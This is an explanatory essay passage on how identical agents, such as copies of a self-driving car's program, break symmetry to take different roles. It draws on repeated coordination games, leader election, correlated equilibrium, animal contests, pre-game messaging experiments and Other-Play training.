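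These records are different inputs, so one program can respond to them with different actions. The rule "whoever went on the first day we differed goes every day" uses a single chance event to give each car a lasting role. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, point out that after this first difference the players can follow any plan, even one that treats them very differently. The only remaining restriction is that the cars would have had each other's roles if the coins had fallen the other way round.

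It takes two days on average for the cars to choose differently. Their choices then distinguish them just as announced random numbers would, but they lose a day's score each time they tie.

To break the symmetry, the cars need memory and some feedback. With two cars, the score is enough feedback, because a car that went and scored knows that the other yielded. If the players learn nothing until the whole game is over, as in an example from Kuzmics and colleagues, they can never break the symmetry.

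What the agents can see matters more in larger teams. Three copies that each choose at random among three roles fill all of them with probability 6/27 in any round, so they need 4.5 rounds on average. If they can see each other's choices, then when two pick the same role and the third picks another, the third can keep its role while the other two toss coins for the remaining two. This reduces the average to about 2.6 rounds.

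### Matching without names for the buttons

Crawford and Haller studied how players can use such precedents when they have to match but share no names for their actions. The earlier example of two panels with unmarked buttons fits this case if the panels also have no numbers. After each round, each agent learns which of its own buttons corresponds to the one the other agent pressed.

With two buttons, play goes as follows:

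1. In the first round, each agent presses a button at random, and they match with probability 1/2.
2. If they match, they have a precedent. Both can press the same button again and match in every later round.
3. If they don't match, each agent can now describe its buttons as "the one I pressed" and "the one the other pressed". But if both stay with their own button, they miss again, and if both move to the other's, they also miss. They match only if one stays and the other moves.
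4. Each agent therefore tosses a coin between staying and moving, and they repeat this until they match.

After a miss, the matching game has the same structure as the running example, with "stay" and "move" in place of "go" and "yield". The agents need two rounds on average to match, and no number of rounds guarantees that they will. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, compare this to two people on a pavement who keep blocking each other as they try to pass.

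A third button lowers the chance of matching in the first round to 1/3. But after a miss, only one button remains unpressed. "The button nobody pressed" refers to the same button for both agents, so if both choose it in the second round, they are certain to match. On average they need 1 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 5/3 rounds to match. Even over two rounds, they can expect 1/3 + 1 ≈ 1.33 matches, compared with 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.25 with two buttons.

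If the agents fail to match in the first round, numbers on their panels would also help, because both agents could then press the button that agent 1 pressed. One round of play is therefore enough to make player names useful for matching.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm worked out the shortest possible times to a first match for any number of buttons:

| Buttons | Average number of rounds | Rounds needed to guarantee a match |
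|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No guarantee |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | No guarantee |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | No guarantee |
| 7 | 2.71 | 4 |

If the number of buttons is odd, the agents can guarantee a match by always choosing among the buttons that nobody has pressed. Each miss uses up two buttons, so if they keep missing, eventually only one is left and both press it. With an even number, they may run out of unused buttons without ever matching.

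With six or more buttons, the agents are faster on average if they ignore the unused buttons after the first miss and each toss a coin to decide whether to stay or move to the other's button, as in the two-button game. With *m* buttons, this takes 3 − 2/*m* rounds on average, which is always fewer than three. With seven buttons, this rule is the fastest on average but doesn't guarantee a match by any particular round, while choosing only unused buttons takes three rounds on average and guarantees a match by the fourth.

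Agents may give up a chance to score to create a precedent. In some of Crawford and Haller's examples, agents sometimes make early choices that are worse than another available action whatever the partner does. Suppose the panels have ten unmarked buttons and a "pass" button that both agents recognise and that never scores. If exactly one agent passes in the first round, then from the next round on both can press the button that the other agent pressed. Without passing, the agents miss 1.8 rounds on average before their first match. If each passes with probability 0.3 in the first round, the average falls to about 1.55.

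### Several rules fit the same history

Once two cars have taken different roles, they can keep those roles or swap them every day. Both rules fit what has happened so far, and either one gets the cars through every time if both cars follow it. But if each car follows a different rule, they clash the next day. Crawford and Haller mention both possibilities in the matching game, where players who have matched on one of two actions can repeat it or alternate between the two.

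Goyal and Janssen conclude that players can't work out how to continue from a precedent alone. A longer record doesn't help, because any finite sequence of past choices fits many rules for future choices. They cite a similar argument by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert that a rational player has a reason to follow a precedent only if the other player will follow it too, and that the other player is in the same position.

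Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, expresses the objection as a game between rules. Suppose the cars meet on only two days, and each car's owner must choose between "keep your role" and "take turns". If the cars haven't differed on the first day, they toss coins again on the second. The expected number of successes for each combination is:

| | Column: keep your role | Column: take turns |
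|---|---|---|
| **Row: keep your role** | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| **Row: take turns** | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Under a shared rule, the chances of success on the two days are 1/2 and 3/4, which add up to 1.25, although Bhaskar's table has 1.5.

This is a matching game, so the owners face the same kind of coordination problem as their cars. If each owner picks a rule at random, they can expect one success in two days, which is no better than if the cars ignored their history and tossed a coin every day. A rule can either repeat or swap the original roles on each remaining day, so the number of rules grows with the number of days. Ten remaining days allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 schedules.

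The objection doesn't apply to every game. After the agents match on one of three unmarked buttons, the other two still look alike, so they can't safely alternate and can be sure of matching again only by repeating the successful button. Goyal and Janssen accept that the best rule is unique in this case, so players who look for the best joint plan will find the same one. The best rule is not unique with two, four, or six or more buttons.

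Kuusisto and Rönnholm end the game at the first match, so they don't need to address how players should continue. They prove that only one rule then has the shortest average time, except with four buttons, and argue that rational players should adopt it. This argument is convincing if the players agree on what they want to minimize. With seven buttons, a player who wants the shortest average time and one who wants a guarantee would follow different rules.

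### How a conflict of interest can select a rule

Bhaskar answers the objection by arguing that a small conflict of interest can make one rule better than the other. In battle of the sexes with payoffs of 2 and 1, each player in the symmetric equilibrium insists on their preferred outcome with probability 2/3. The players coordinate 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 of the time, and each receives 2/3 on average.

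Now suppose they play twice and both rounds count equally. If they fail to coordinate in the first round, each expects 2/3 from the second. If they succeed, the payoffs depend on the rule:

- **Keep your role.** The player who insisted gets 2 + 2 = 4 in total, and the one who conceded gets 1 + 1 = 2. If the other player insists with probability *p*, insisting is worth 2/3 × *p* + 4(1 − *p*) and conceding is worth 2*p* + 2/3 × (1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* = 5/7.
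- **Take turns.** The player who insisted gets 2 + 1 = 3, and the one who conceded gets 1 + 2 = 3. Nobody has a reason to prefer insisting in the first round, so *p* = 1/2.

| Rule | Probability of insisting in round 1 | Chance of coordinating in round 1 | Expected total for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the history | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Keep your role | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.62 |
| Take turns | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.83 |

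If players keep their roles after they first coordinate, getting the better role first is worth more, so both players insist on it more often and clash more often. Taking turns removes this incentive. Bhaskar calls keeping roles the "bourgeois" rule and taking turns the "egalitarian" rule. The egalitarian rule is better for both players even if they don't care about fairness. Choosing between the rules therefore resembles Hi-Lo, where one solution is better for both players, rather than a matching game with two equally good solutions.

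He argues that the slightest conflict of interest is enough, but the advantage of taking turns can then be tiny. If the better role has a payoff of 1.01 instead of 2, taking turns improves the expected total by only about 0.00003. Perfectly rational players would notice this, but it seems unlikely to influence anyone else.

Taking turns also helps in Chicken, but for a different reason. With the payoffs used for the best symmetric plan (5 and 2 if the agents differ, 3 each if both yield, 0 if both go), two independent rounds of the symmetric equilibrium give each agent an average total of 5. Under "keep your role", each agent goes with probability 3/4 in the first round and averages 4.375, which is less than it would get without a memory. Under "take turns", each goes with probability 1/4 and averages 5.875. The chance of taking different roles in the first round is 0.375 under both rules.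 Taking turns does better because agents that fail to take different roles usually both yield and get 3 each, whereas under "keep your role" they usually both go and get 0.

Keeping roles can do more damage the longer the game lasts. Suppose battle of the sexes continues after each round with probability 0.99, so that it lasts 100 rounds on average, and the first player to insist alone keeps the better role until the end. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player insists about 99% of the time until one gives way, which takes about 51 rounds on average if the game lasts long enough. Each player can expect a total payoff of about 100, no more than from taking the worse role in every round. If they take turns instead, each can expect about 148.

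Kuzmics and colleagues prove a more general version for games in which players must divide any number of unequally paid roles. If the later division is unequal, players in a symmetric equilibrium can't come close to the highest total payoff, however patient they are. More patient players lose less from each round of delay, but they also hold out for longer. The proof covers strategies that respond in the same way to every failed round.

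The same contest can spoil negotiations before a game played only once. In a model by Joseph Farrell that Kuzmics and colleagues describe, two players can claim the better role in each of several rounds, and the first to claim it when the other does not gets it. Both claim it too often for coordination to be certain, however many rounds they have.

### Which way of taking turns?

Over more than two rounds, requiring equal shares is no longer enough to determine a single rule. Suppose the players coordinate in the first of four equally weighted rounds. Call the player who gets the better role in that round A and the other player B, and list who has the better role in each round. The sequences AABB, ABAB and ABBA all give each player the better role twice.

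Bhaskar shows that discounting, which gives less weight to later rounds, usually breaks the tie. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the weights of the four rounds are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The first player's advantage, as a multiple of the payoff difference between the roles, is 0.361 under AABB, 0.181 under ABAB and 0.019 under ABBA. For almost every discount factor, a game with a fixed number of rounds has exactly one best rule.

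In an endless game, the best rule is unique only if each round counts at most half as much as the one before. Under that rule, the player who gets the better role first has the worse one in every later round. More patient players can equalize their payoffs exactly in infinitely many ways, so they again have to choose a rule.

Kuzmics and colleagues looked for a rule that works well for all very patient players. If the better role always goes to the player who is behind, the order approaches the Thue–Morse sequence. The sequence starts with A and repeatedly adds a copy of itself with A and B swapped, giving AB, then ABBA, then ABBABAAB. If players are patient enough, it treats them more equally than any given repeating pattern.

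The sequence is also hard to follow, because no program with a fixed, finite memory can produce all of it. Simple alternation needs only three internal states, one for tossing coins and one for each role. Kuzmics and colleagues therefore suggest that people will choose the simplest of the nearly efficient rules, which for two players is taking turns.

### What copies still have to get right

Copies escape Bhaskar's objection as long as their shared program contains one fixed rule for continuing. The rule can be arbitrary, such as an irregular schedule of a thousand days that no two strangers would choose independently. But if each copy picked its rule with a private coin toss, they would face the table of rules above.

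An update that reaches only one of the cars also brings the problem back. Suppose that if the cars took different roles yesterday, the old version repeats its action and the new version switches. If the cars acted alike, both versions toss a coin. A car running the old version and a car running the new one will clash on the day after every success. On average, they get through one day in three, which is worse than if they tossed a coin every day.

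Changing partners weakens a precedent too. Kuzmics and colleagues consider people who start with the action they last took with a previous partner. If ten cars do this, and five last went and five last yielded, a car that went has nine possible new partners, five of which yielded. The two cars therefore take different roles with probability 5/9, barely more than the 1/2 they would get by flipping coins. To do better, a fleet would need lasting names that hold for all its members, or each car would need to recognise its partners and keep a separate record for each.

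Whether copies should keep their roles or take turns depends on who controls them. If one owner controls both copies and only their combined payoff matters, both can insist with probability 1/2 until they differ, whichever rule they follow afterwards. In the two-round battle of the sexes, each then gets 1.875 on average under either rule. Keeping roles gives lower payoffs than taking turns only if each agent, or its owner, can change its probability of insisting for its own benefit. Taking turns removes most of the incentive to do so.

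### How people use precedents

Human players have no shared program, so experiments with them test whether people find the same rule independently. In *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy had pairs play a matching game twice, with no common description of the options in the first round. According to Kuzmics and colleagues, many participants played the optimal strategy with three options, but most failed to do so with nine. Blume and Gneezy conclude that people may not use the best strategy even when it is unique, and that irrelevant information can also interfere.

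Players may fail to coordinate because they don't see the solution or because they doubt that their partner sees it. Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, separated these explanations by having people play against themselves as well as against a partner. Each session had 30 participants, who chose among the five sectors of a disk, two black and three white. The experimenters rotated and flipped the disk at random between presentations, so players couldn't rely on a description such as "the top sector". But they could always recognise one white sector, for instance because it lay between the two black ones.

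Some participants failed to match even their own choice, so they evidently hadn't found that sector. Participants also chose differently with a partner than with themselves, which suggests that some saw the solution but didn't trust their partner to see it. Copies that have the same information and know they are copies can't have this problem of trust, but they can still fail to find the solution.

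Learning from failure is even harder when people can't see what their partner did. In *Organizational Learning*, Franco, Blume and Duffy (2004) had each member of a pair choose between two actions, and only one of the four combinations succeeded. The players couldn't communicate or observe each other's actions.

A person playing alone with two actions can simply switch after a failure. Suppose two players both do this after a first failure and fail again. Both untried combinations now require one player to switch while the other stays, so the players are back in the running example. If both always switch, they will only repeat the two combinations that have already failed.

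In preliminary results, Franco and colleagues found that paired players switched less often than people deciding alone, as the theory predicts. The published study, *Decentralized Organizational Learning* (Blume, Duffy and Franco, 2009), also supports the theory's predictions about how behaviour changes with conditions such as group size. Support for these predictions is weaker than evidence that people play the optimal strategy.

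### How people divide unequal roles

Kuzmics and colleagues tested lasting divisions of roles in 13 sessions with students at the California Institute of Technology. In groups of two, each player chose a high or a low payoff and received it only if the other player chose differently. The payoffs were 30 and 10 points in most sessions and 30 and 1 in another. In groups of three, all three choices had to differ. Each session had ten matches with randomly formed groups. A match either lasted 20 rounds or ended with probability 1/12 after each round.

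After their first success, the pairs coordinated in 93% of rounds. In 81% of matches that continued after a first success, the pair took turns from then on without a mistake. In one session, players were shown the difference between their total earnings, to encourage them to give the high payoff to whoever was behind. Even then, 74% alternated perfectly.

Groups of three had more trouble, and what they could see made a large difference:

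| | Two players | Three players, own payoff only | Three players, others' choices visible after the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds coordinated after the first success | 93% | 34% | 68% |
| Groups that shared the roles by a perfect cycle from then on | 81% | 3% | 30% |

With three players, a first success gives each player a different history, which in theory is enough to support any later division of roles. But if the players then try different rules, those who see only their own payoff can't tell who did what. These players more often kept the same roles, even though this made their earnings very unequal.

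The groups of three also had more than one way to share the roles. When the payoffs were 30, 20 and 10, the groups that shared the roles efficiently had two players alternate between the highest and lowest payoffs while the third kept the middle one. With other payoffs, groups that rotated always moved through the roles in order of increasing payoff. But the buttons were arranged on the screen in the same order, so the players may have just been moving from left to right.

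The results fit the theory that people choose simple rules with nearly equal payoffs, but they don't show that avoiding clashes at the start is why people share equally. A taste for fairness or a habit of taking turns would produce the same alternation. The first rounds provide a better test. In matches of 20 equally weighted rounds with payoffs of 30 and 10, players who expect to take turns should choose the high payoff half the time when an even number of rounds remains and at least 62% of the time when an odd number remains. Players chose it 59% of the time, both overall and when an even number of rounds remained.

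## Outside differences that assign the roles

Cars that toss coins until they differ lose a day's score each time they clash. They can avoid this cost if something already distinguishes them when they first meet, such as their serial numbers or the end of the passage at which each one stands. Such a difference assigns the roles if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a different value for each agent.
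2. Each agent knows its own value and how it compares with the others' values.
3. All agents use the same rule to turn values into roles.

Suppose the cars have serial numbers 4107 and 4112, send each other these numbers, and both follow the rule "the lower number goes first". Car 4107 then always goes first and car 4112 yields, without a coin toss.

The second condition, that each agent knows which side of the difference it is on, is easy to overlook. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), Maynard Smith and Parker imagine two animals of different sizes, neither of which knows whether it is the larger. The difference may affect who wins a fight, but it can't affect what either animal decides to do. Similarly, a car with serial number 4107 can't determine whether its number is the lower one if it can't find out the other car's number.

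| Difference | How it can work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The manufacturer gives every car its own, and the cars exchange them | Two cars have the same number by mistake, or can't read each other's |
| Player or seat number | An agent that knows it is number 1 of 2 also knows the other's number | Each agent does the numbering itself and starts with itself |
| Position | Both agents see the same layout | Each agent describes the layout from its own side |
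| Arrival time | The later agent sees that the other is already there | The agents arrive so close together that each thinks it was first |
| Private observation | The agents exchange what they observed, or one observation reveals the other | Neither agent knows what the other observed |

"Give way to traffic from the right" is a familiar rule that assigns roles by position. When two cars reach a crossing at right angles, exactly one has the other on its right, so that car waits and the other goes. When two cars meet head on, neither has the other on its right, so the rule assigns no roles. If four cars arrive at once, one on each road, every car has another on its right and all four wait. Their positions differ, but the rule depends only on whether a car has another on its right, which is true of all four.

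Private observations that the agents can't compare, such as each car's own battery level, are little better than coin flips for assigning roles. The same is true of random numbers that the cars don't announce.

Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, study such observations for any number of identical users. Each user receives its own output from a channel that treats all users alike, then chooses a number between 1 and the number of users. The users succeed if they all choose different numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability of failure for any program the users could share, including one that makes random draws and adapts to earlier observations. In one setting where users detect collisions reliably, they can do better by competing directly for the numbers than by any method that first uses the observations to name each user.

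### Electing a leader by number

Angluin's theorem rules out a deterministic election among identical processors on a ring, but the election becomes easy once each processor has a different number. Ernest Chang and Rosemary Roberts published a simple method in 1979. Each processor needs to know only its own number, not the other numbers or how many processors there are.

Every processor first sends its number to its clockwise neighbour. When a number arrives, the processor compares it with its own:

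- If the number is larger, the processor passes it on.
- If the number is smaller, the processor discards it.
- If the number is equal to its own, the processor becomes the leader.

Suppose four processors have the numbers 3, 7, 2 and 5, in clockwise order, and all start together:

| Step | Numbers that arrive | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 at processor 7, 7 at processor 2, 2 at processor 5, 5 at processor 3 | Processors 7 and 5 discard what they receive. Processors 2 and 3 pass it on. |
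| 2 | 7 at processor 5, 5 at processor 7 | Processor 5 passes on the 7. Processor 7 discards the 5. |
| 3 | 7 at processor 3 | Processor 3 passes on the 7. |
| 4 | 7 at processor 7 | Processor 7 becomes the leader. |

Every number except the highest reaches a processor with a larger one, so only the highest can travel all the way round. The election took eight messages. The leader then sends an announcement round the ring, which takes four more messages.

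The order of the numbers affects how many messages the election takes. It takes seven if the numbers increase clockwise, because the three smaller numbers then go no further than the next processor, and ten if they decrease clockwise.

The method can produce more than one leader if the numbers are not all different. If the ring is 7, 2, 7, 5, each processor with a 7 receives the other's 7, takes it for its own, and becomes a leader. If all four have the same number, all four become leaders after the first step. Random numbers, such as those in the protocol of Patil and colleagues, can serve as temporary identifiers, but a tie causes the same problem.

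Even different numbers may not be enough if the processors have conflicting information about which of them are running. In another method, the bully algorithm, every processor starts with a list of all the numbers, but some processors may have stopped working. A processor that detects that the leader has stopped sends a message to every processor with a higher number. If none replies in time, it makes itself the leader. If a higher-numbered processor is running but slow to reply, both may treat their own number as the highest in use.

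### Traffic lights and public coins

A driver who sees a green light knows that the driver on the cross street sees red, so the two don't have to compare numbers. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Correlated Equilibrium*, describe the traffic light as "a fair randomizing device" that lets one driver go and makes the other wait.

Robert Aumann introduced the general idea of correlated equilibrium in 1974. A device draws a combination of recommended actions from a distribution that all players know, and shows each player only their own recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can raise their expected payoff by disobeying, provided the others obey. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the device recommends *a* to Row and *b* to Column. For every action *a* that it may recommend to Row, and every alternative *a*′, the following must hold:

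Σ_b *p*(*a*, *b*) × [*u*₁(*a*, *b*) − *u*₁(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0

Column's condition has the same form. Every Nash equilibrium also meets these conditions, as the special case in which a player's recommendation contains no information about the other player's.

Lecture notes also called *Correlated equilibrium* use these payoffs for two cars at a crossing:

| Crossing | Column: stop | Column: go |
|---|---|---|
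| **Row: stop** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: go** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

In the symmetric equilibrium without a light, each car goes with probability 1/101. Both cars stop 98% of the time, they crash about once in 10,000 attempts, and each has an expected payoff of 0. A light can instead give green to each road half the time. If the other driver obeys the light, a driver with green gets 1 by going and 0 by stopping, while a driver with red gets −100 by going and 0 by stopping. Both therefore have a reason to obey, and each gets 1/2 on average.

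Recommendations can reveal less than a traffic light does. Take a version of Chicken in which both players get 6 if both yield, a player who goes alone gets 7 while the other gets 2, and both get 0 if both go. A device picks one of three combinations with equal probability: only Row goes, only Column goes, or both yield. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to go or yield, so obeying gives an expected 4 and going gives 3.5. On average, each player gets 5, compared with 4.5 if a fair draw always sends exactly one of them. The recommendations must be private, because a player who could see that both were told to yield would go instead.

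In Chicken, a coin that both drivers see can't replace the traffic light unless the drivers have names, because without names both copies get the same instruction. In the version where each gets 3 if both yield, a shared coin without names can't raise a copy's average payoff above the 3.06 of the best symmetric plan.

In battle of the sexes, a public coin works even when the players have no names, provided they both know the venues by name. They can agree to go to the concert on heads and the match on tails. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, notes that these names hide the difficulty of dividing the roles. If the players know their actions only as insisting and conceding, they again get the same instruction from the coin, so both insist or both concede.

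Unlike a coin between the cars, a traffic light has a separate lamp for each road and wiring that ensures the lamps show different colours.

### Owners and intruders

Animals can settle contests by a difference between them, without a designed signal. Maynard Smith and Parker look for evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, a rare mutant with another strategy can't spread.

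In their simplest contest, two animals compete for something worth *V*. Each can escalate, which means fighting until it is injured or the other retreats, or display, which means threatening but retreating if the other escalates. An injury costs *D*. With *V* = 4 and *D* = 10, an animal's expected payoffs are:

| | Other escalates | Other displays |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalate** | −3 | 4 |
| **Display** | 0 | 2 |

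If the animals cannot tell their roles apart, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability *V*/*D* = 0.4, and each animal gets 1.2 on average. Now suppose that in each contest one animal arrives first and both know which one. If every animal escalates as the owner and displays as the intruder, owners get 4 and intruders get 0. An animal that takes each role equally often gets 2 on average, and neither animal is injured.

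A mutant can't improve on this rule, because an intruder that escalates gets −3 instead of 0, and an owner that displays gets 2 instead of 4. But the same calculation applies if intruders escalate and owners give way, so the reverse rule is also stable.

Maynard Smith and Parker call this kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry because it affects neither the value of winning nor the chance of winning a fight. They give no real example because they doubt that any actual difference leaves both completely unaffected. *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests* later proposed a possible example.

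Selten (1988), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, first published in 1980, proves that if two opponents always have different roles, a stable strategy must choose a definite action in each role rather than randomize. If owners escalated at random, both actions would have to give an owner the same payoff, so a mutant that always escalated as an owner would do just as well. In a population without roles, too many escalating mutants would meet each other and suffer. But an owner never meets another owner, so nothing stops the mutants from spreading.

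Geritz (2011) adds that neither the kind of difference nor its size matters in this model, as long as both players recognise it. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* connects these contests to Aumann's theory. If the difference doesn't affect payoffs, the stable patterns of behaviour are exactly the symmetric correlated equilibria in which disobeying the signal would make a player strictly worse off. Arriving first can then serve as that signal, as a green light does for drivers.

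If the difference does affect payoffs, the two rules are no longer equally plausible. Suppose owners gain more by winning than intruders do. Maynard Smith and Parker call the rule that the owner persists "common-sense" and the rule that the intruder persists "paradoxical". Both can be stable, but a population that starts out ignoring ownership would evolve towards the common-sense rule. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, add that either rule is stable only if animals would do each other enough damage in a fight. Because animals that follow the rule never fight, evolution may not preserve this threat, which makes the paradoxical rule even less likely.

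An animal can also stop following a rule that always gives it the losing role. An intruder that can't breed without a territory, for example, has little to lose by fighting for one. Whether an animal owns a territory usually changes over its lifetime, but a car's serial number is fixed, so a car with a high number might have to wait at every passage. This may matter to someone who has bought only that car, though not to someone who owns the whole fleet and cares only about its total score.

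### Letting one player speak

Messages before a game help people divide roles mainly when only one of them can send one. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, had people play a symmetric version of the game once per pairing. In some sessions, they couldn't communicate. In others, one or both players could first indicate which action they planned to take, without having to keep to it. The table gives the rates from Crawford's survey, which combines this experiment with two later ones by Cooper and colleagues:

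| Messages before the game | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| One round, both players | 55% |
| One player only | 95% |

When only one player in each pair could send a message, the pair almost always ended up at the outcome the sender preferred. The experimenters had already made the players different by choosing who could send, and both players knew who that was. The receiver might have preferred the other outcome, but following the sender was still better than failing to coordinate.

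If both players send a message, their positions are symmetric again and both have a reason to insist. In the 1989 experiment, three rounds of messages raised the rate only from 55% to 63%.

These results are close to the predictions of Farrell's model of negotiation, in which players who reach no agreement fall back on the symmetric equilibrium. With payoffs of 2 and 1, they then coordinate 4/9 of the time and get an average of 2/3 each. If each player announces "insist" with probability *p* in a single round of messages, insisting is worth 2/3 × *p* + 2(1 − *p*) and conceding is worth *p* + 2/3 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 4/5, so players insist with that probability in equilibrium. Their announcements differ with probability 0.32, so they coordinate with probability 0.32 + 0.68 × 4/9 ≈ 0.62. Two rounds raise this to 0.66, and no number of rounds raises it above 2/3.

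In some games, such as the stag hunt, two-way messages work better than one-way messages. In a stag hunt, both players do best if both choose a risky joint project, but each has a safe alternative. They can take the same role, so they only need reassurance that the other will join in. In Crawford's survey, 90% of pairs coordinated on the better outcome when both players could send messages, 53% when only one could, and almost none when neither could.

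Singling out one player may affect play even without a message. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one player choose between a certain payoff and playing the game. In theory, a player who gives up the certain payoff shows that they expect a better one and therefore plan to insist on it. Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for this explanation. They conclude that the option also influenced play because only one player had it, which made one of the outcomes stand out.

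*Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which each player's preferences were known only to that player. About 80% of messages about these preferences were true whether one or both players could send them, but players earned more when only one could.

Laboratory experiments may understate what people can achieve by talking. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, thinks that people who can speak freely probably solve such problems much more efficiently than Farrell's model predicts. In ordinary conversation, one person often speaks first or has a better reason for wanting a particular role, and either difference can help decide who takes which role. Copies that exchange identical messages at the same moment have neither difference to use. If an operator lets only one of them send a message,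 they can follow the rule "the sender goes and the receiver yields", whatever the message contains.

### Lower number first or higher number first?

"The lower number goes first" and "the higher number goes first" are equally good rules for the two cars, as long as both use the same one, so choosing a rule is a matching game. Copies can't take different roles by reasoning alone, but with serial numbers they only need to choose the same rule, and their similarity helps them do that.

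Strangers don't have this advantage and may need someone to suggest a rule. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which pairs chose among three equally good and fair equilibria. They coordinated 40% of the time on their own and 98% of the time after a public suggestion that they were free to ignore. Suggestions that favoured one player worked only 16% of the time.

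Strangers can sometimes benefit from thinking differently, however. Crawford's 2017 lecture considers people who reason to different depths about battle of the sexes. First-level players expect their partner to choose at random, so they insist on their own favourite. Second-level players expect their partner to insist, so they concede. If half the population is at each level, pairs coordinate half the time, slightly more often than in the symmetric equilibrium, where the rate is 4/9. Two copies at the same level would both insist or both concede, so they would never coordinate this way.

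Yuan and colleagues apply the idea of a shared rule to language models that have to divide a set of targets. More than one division is usually sensible, because agents can order the targets by name, position, distance or difficulty. They argue that agents that reason alike reach the same division more readily than agents with different styles of reasoning, which may reach different ones. Each agent's role then determines which part it takes.

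Copies can still end up with different rules. If two copies make their own random draws while they reason, and each settles on "lower first" with probability 0.9, they choose the same rule with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. That is better than the 0.5 they would get from coin tosses, but the operator could guarantee agreement by writing the rule into the program.

A deterministic program can also fail, because the serial numbers that distinguish the copies are part of their input. If the program looks for a rule that seems natural given its own number, the car with 4107 might choose "odd numbers go first" and the car with 4112 "even numbers go first", so both go. To avoid this, the program has to choose the rule using only information that both copies share, before looking up its own number. The same precaution applies to choosing which difference to use when several are available. If one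 car uses arrival times because it saw the other arrive, and the other uses serial numbers because it didn't, both may go again.

Finally, the copies need to report their values honestly. This is not a problem if one company runs both cars, but an owner who wants a particular car to go first could have it report a lower number than its real one. Maynard Smith and Parker discuss similar bluffing in animals, whose manes or crests can make them look like better fighters than they are. If several owners bluff, two cars may both report the lowest possible number, and the numbers then no longer assign the roles.

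## Other-Play and training against arbitrary conventions

The rule "the lower number goes first" works for copies because it is part of the program they share. Two cars from different companies may each follow a sensible rule and still clash because their rules differ. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to train agents to coordinate with agents they did not train with.

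Hu and colleagues study what they call zero-shot coordination. Several designers each build an agent for the same cooperative game. The designers can agree on a training method, but not on what the agents should do. They train their agents separately, and the agents then have to coordinate the first time they meet. The paper's example is self-driving cars from several firms that meet in new traffic situations every day.

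The usual training method, self-play, trains all the players together as one team. The team can adopt any convention that scores well, and a team from another training run may adopt a different one. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that avoid a collision if they both swerve left or both swerve right. Each training run settles on a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

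### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. If all ten levers pay 1 and nothing tells them apart, the players can only guess, and they match with probability 1/10. Now suppose that one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1:

| Plan for both players | Expected score with a stranger |
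|---|---|
| Pull one of the nine 1.0 levers at random | 1 × 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever is the better choice for the same reason as the recognisable $5 object among three indistinguishable $12 ones. Self-play doesn't lead to this choice, because a team that trains together can settle on one of the 1.0 levers and score 1. Reasoning about the partner level by level doesn't lead to it either, because against a partner who pulls any of the ten levers at random, a 1.0 lever has an expected score of 0.1 and the 0.9 lever only 0.09.

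### How Other-Play works

Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when agent 1 uses policy π₁ and agent 2 uses policy π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest value of

E_φ[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here φ is a relabelling drawn uniformly at random from the game's symmetries, φ(π₂) is agent 2's policy under the new labels, and E_φ is the average over these relabellings. In Hu and colleagues' version, the symmetries rename the game's actions, observations and states, but not its players.

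In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry. If both policies pull the same 1.0 lever, a random reshuffling moves the partner's choice to each of the nine with equal probability, so the pair scores 1/9 on average. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so two policies that choose it still score 0.9.

To train agents on this objective, Hu and colleagues give each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every practice game. In a card game, one agent might see the red cards as blue while the other sees them as green. A convention such as "a hint about red means play your first card" then fails in most practice games, so the agents learn to avoid it.

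### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They have a limited supply of hints, which they can use to tell their partner which cards have a certain colour or number. Together they try to play the cards of each of five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Swapping the colours doesn't change the rules, so the researchers used these swaps as symmetries.

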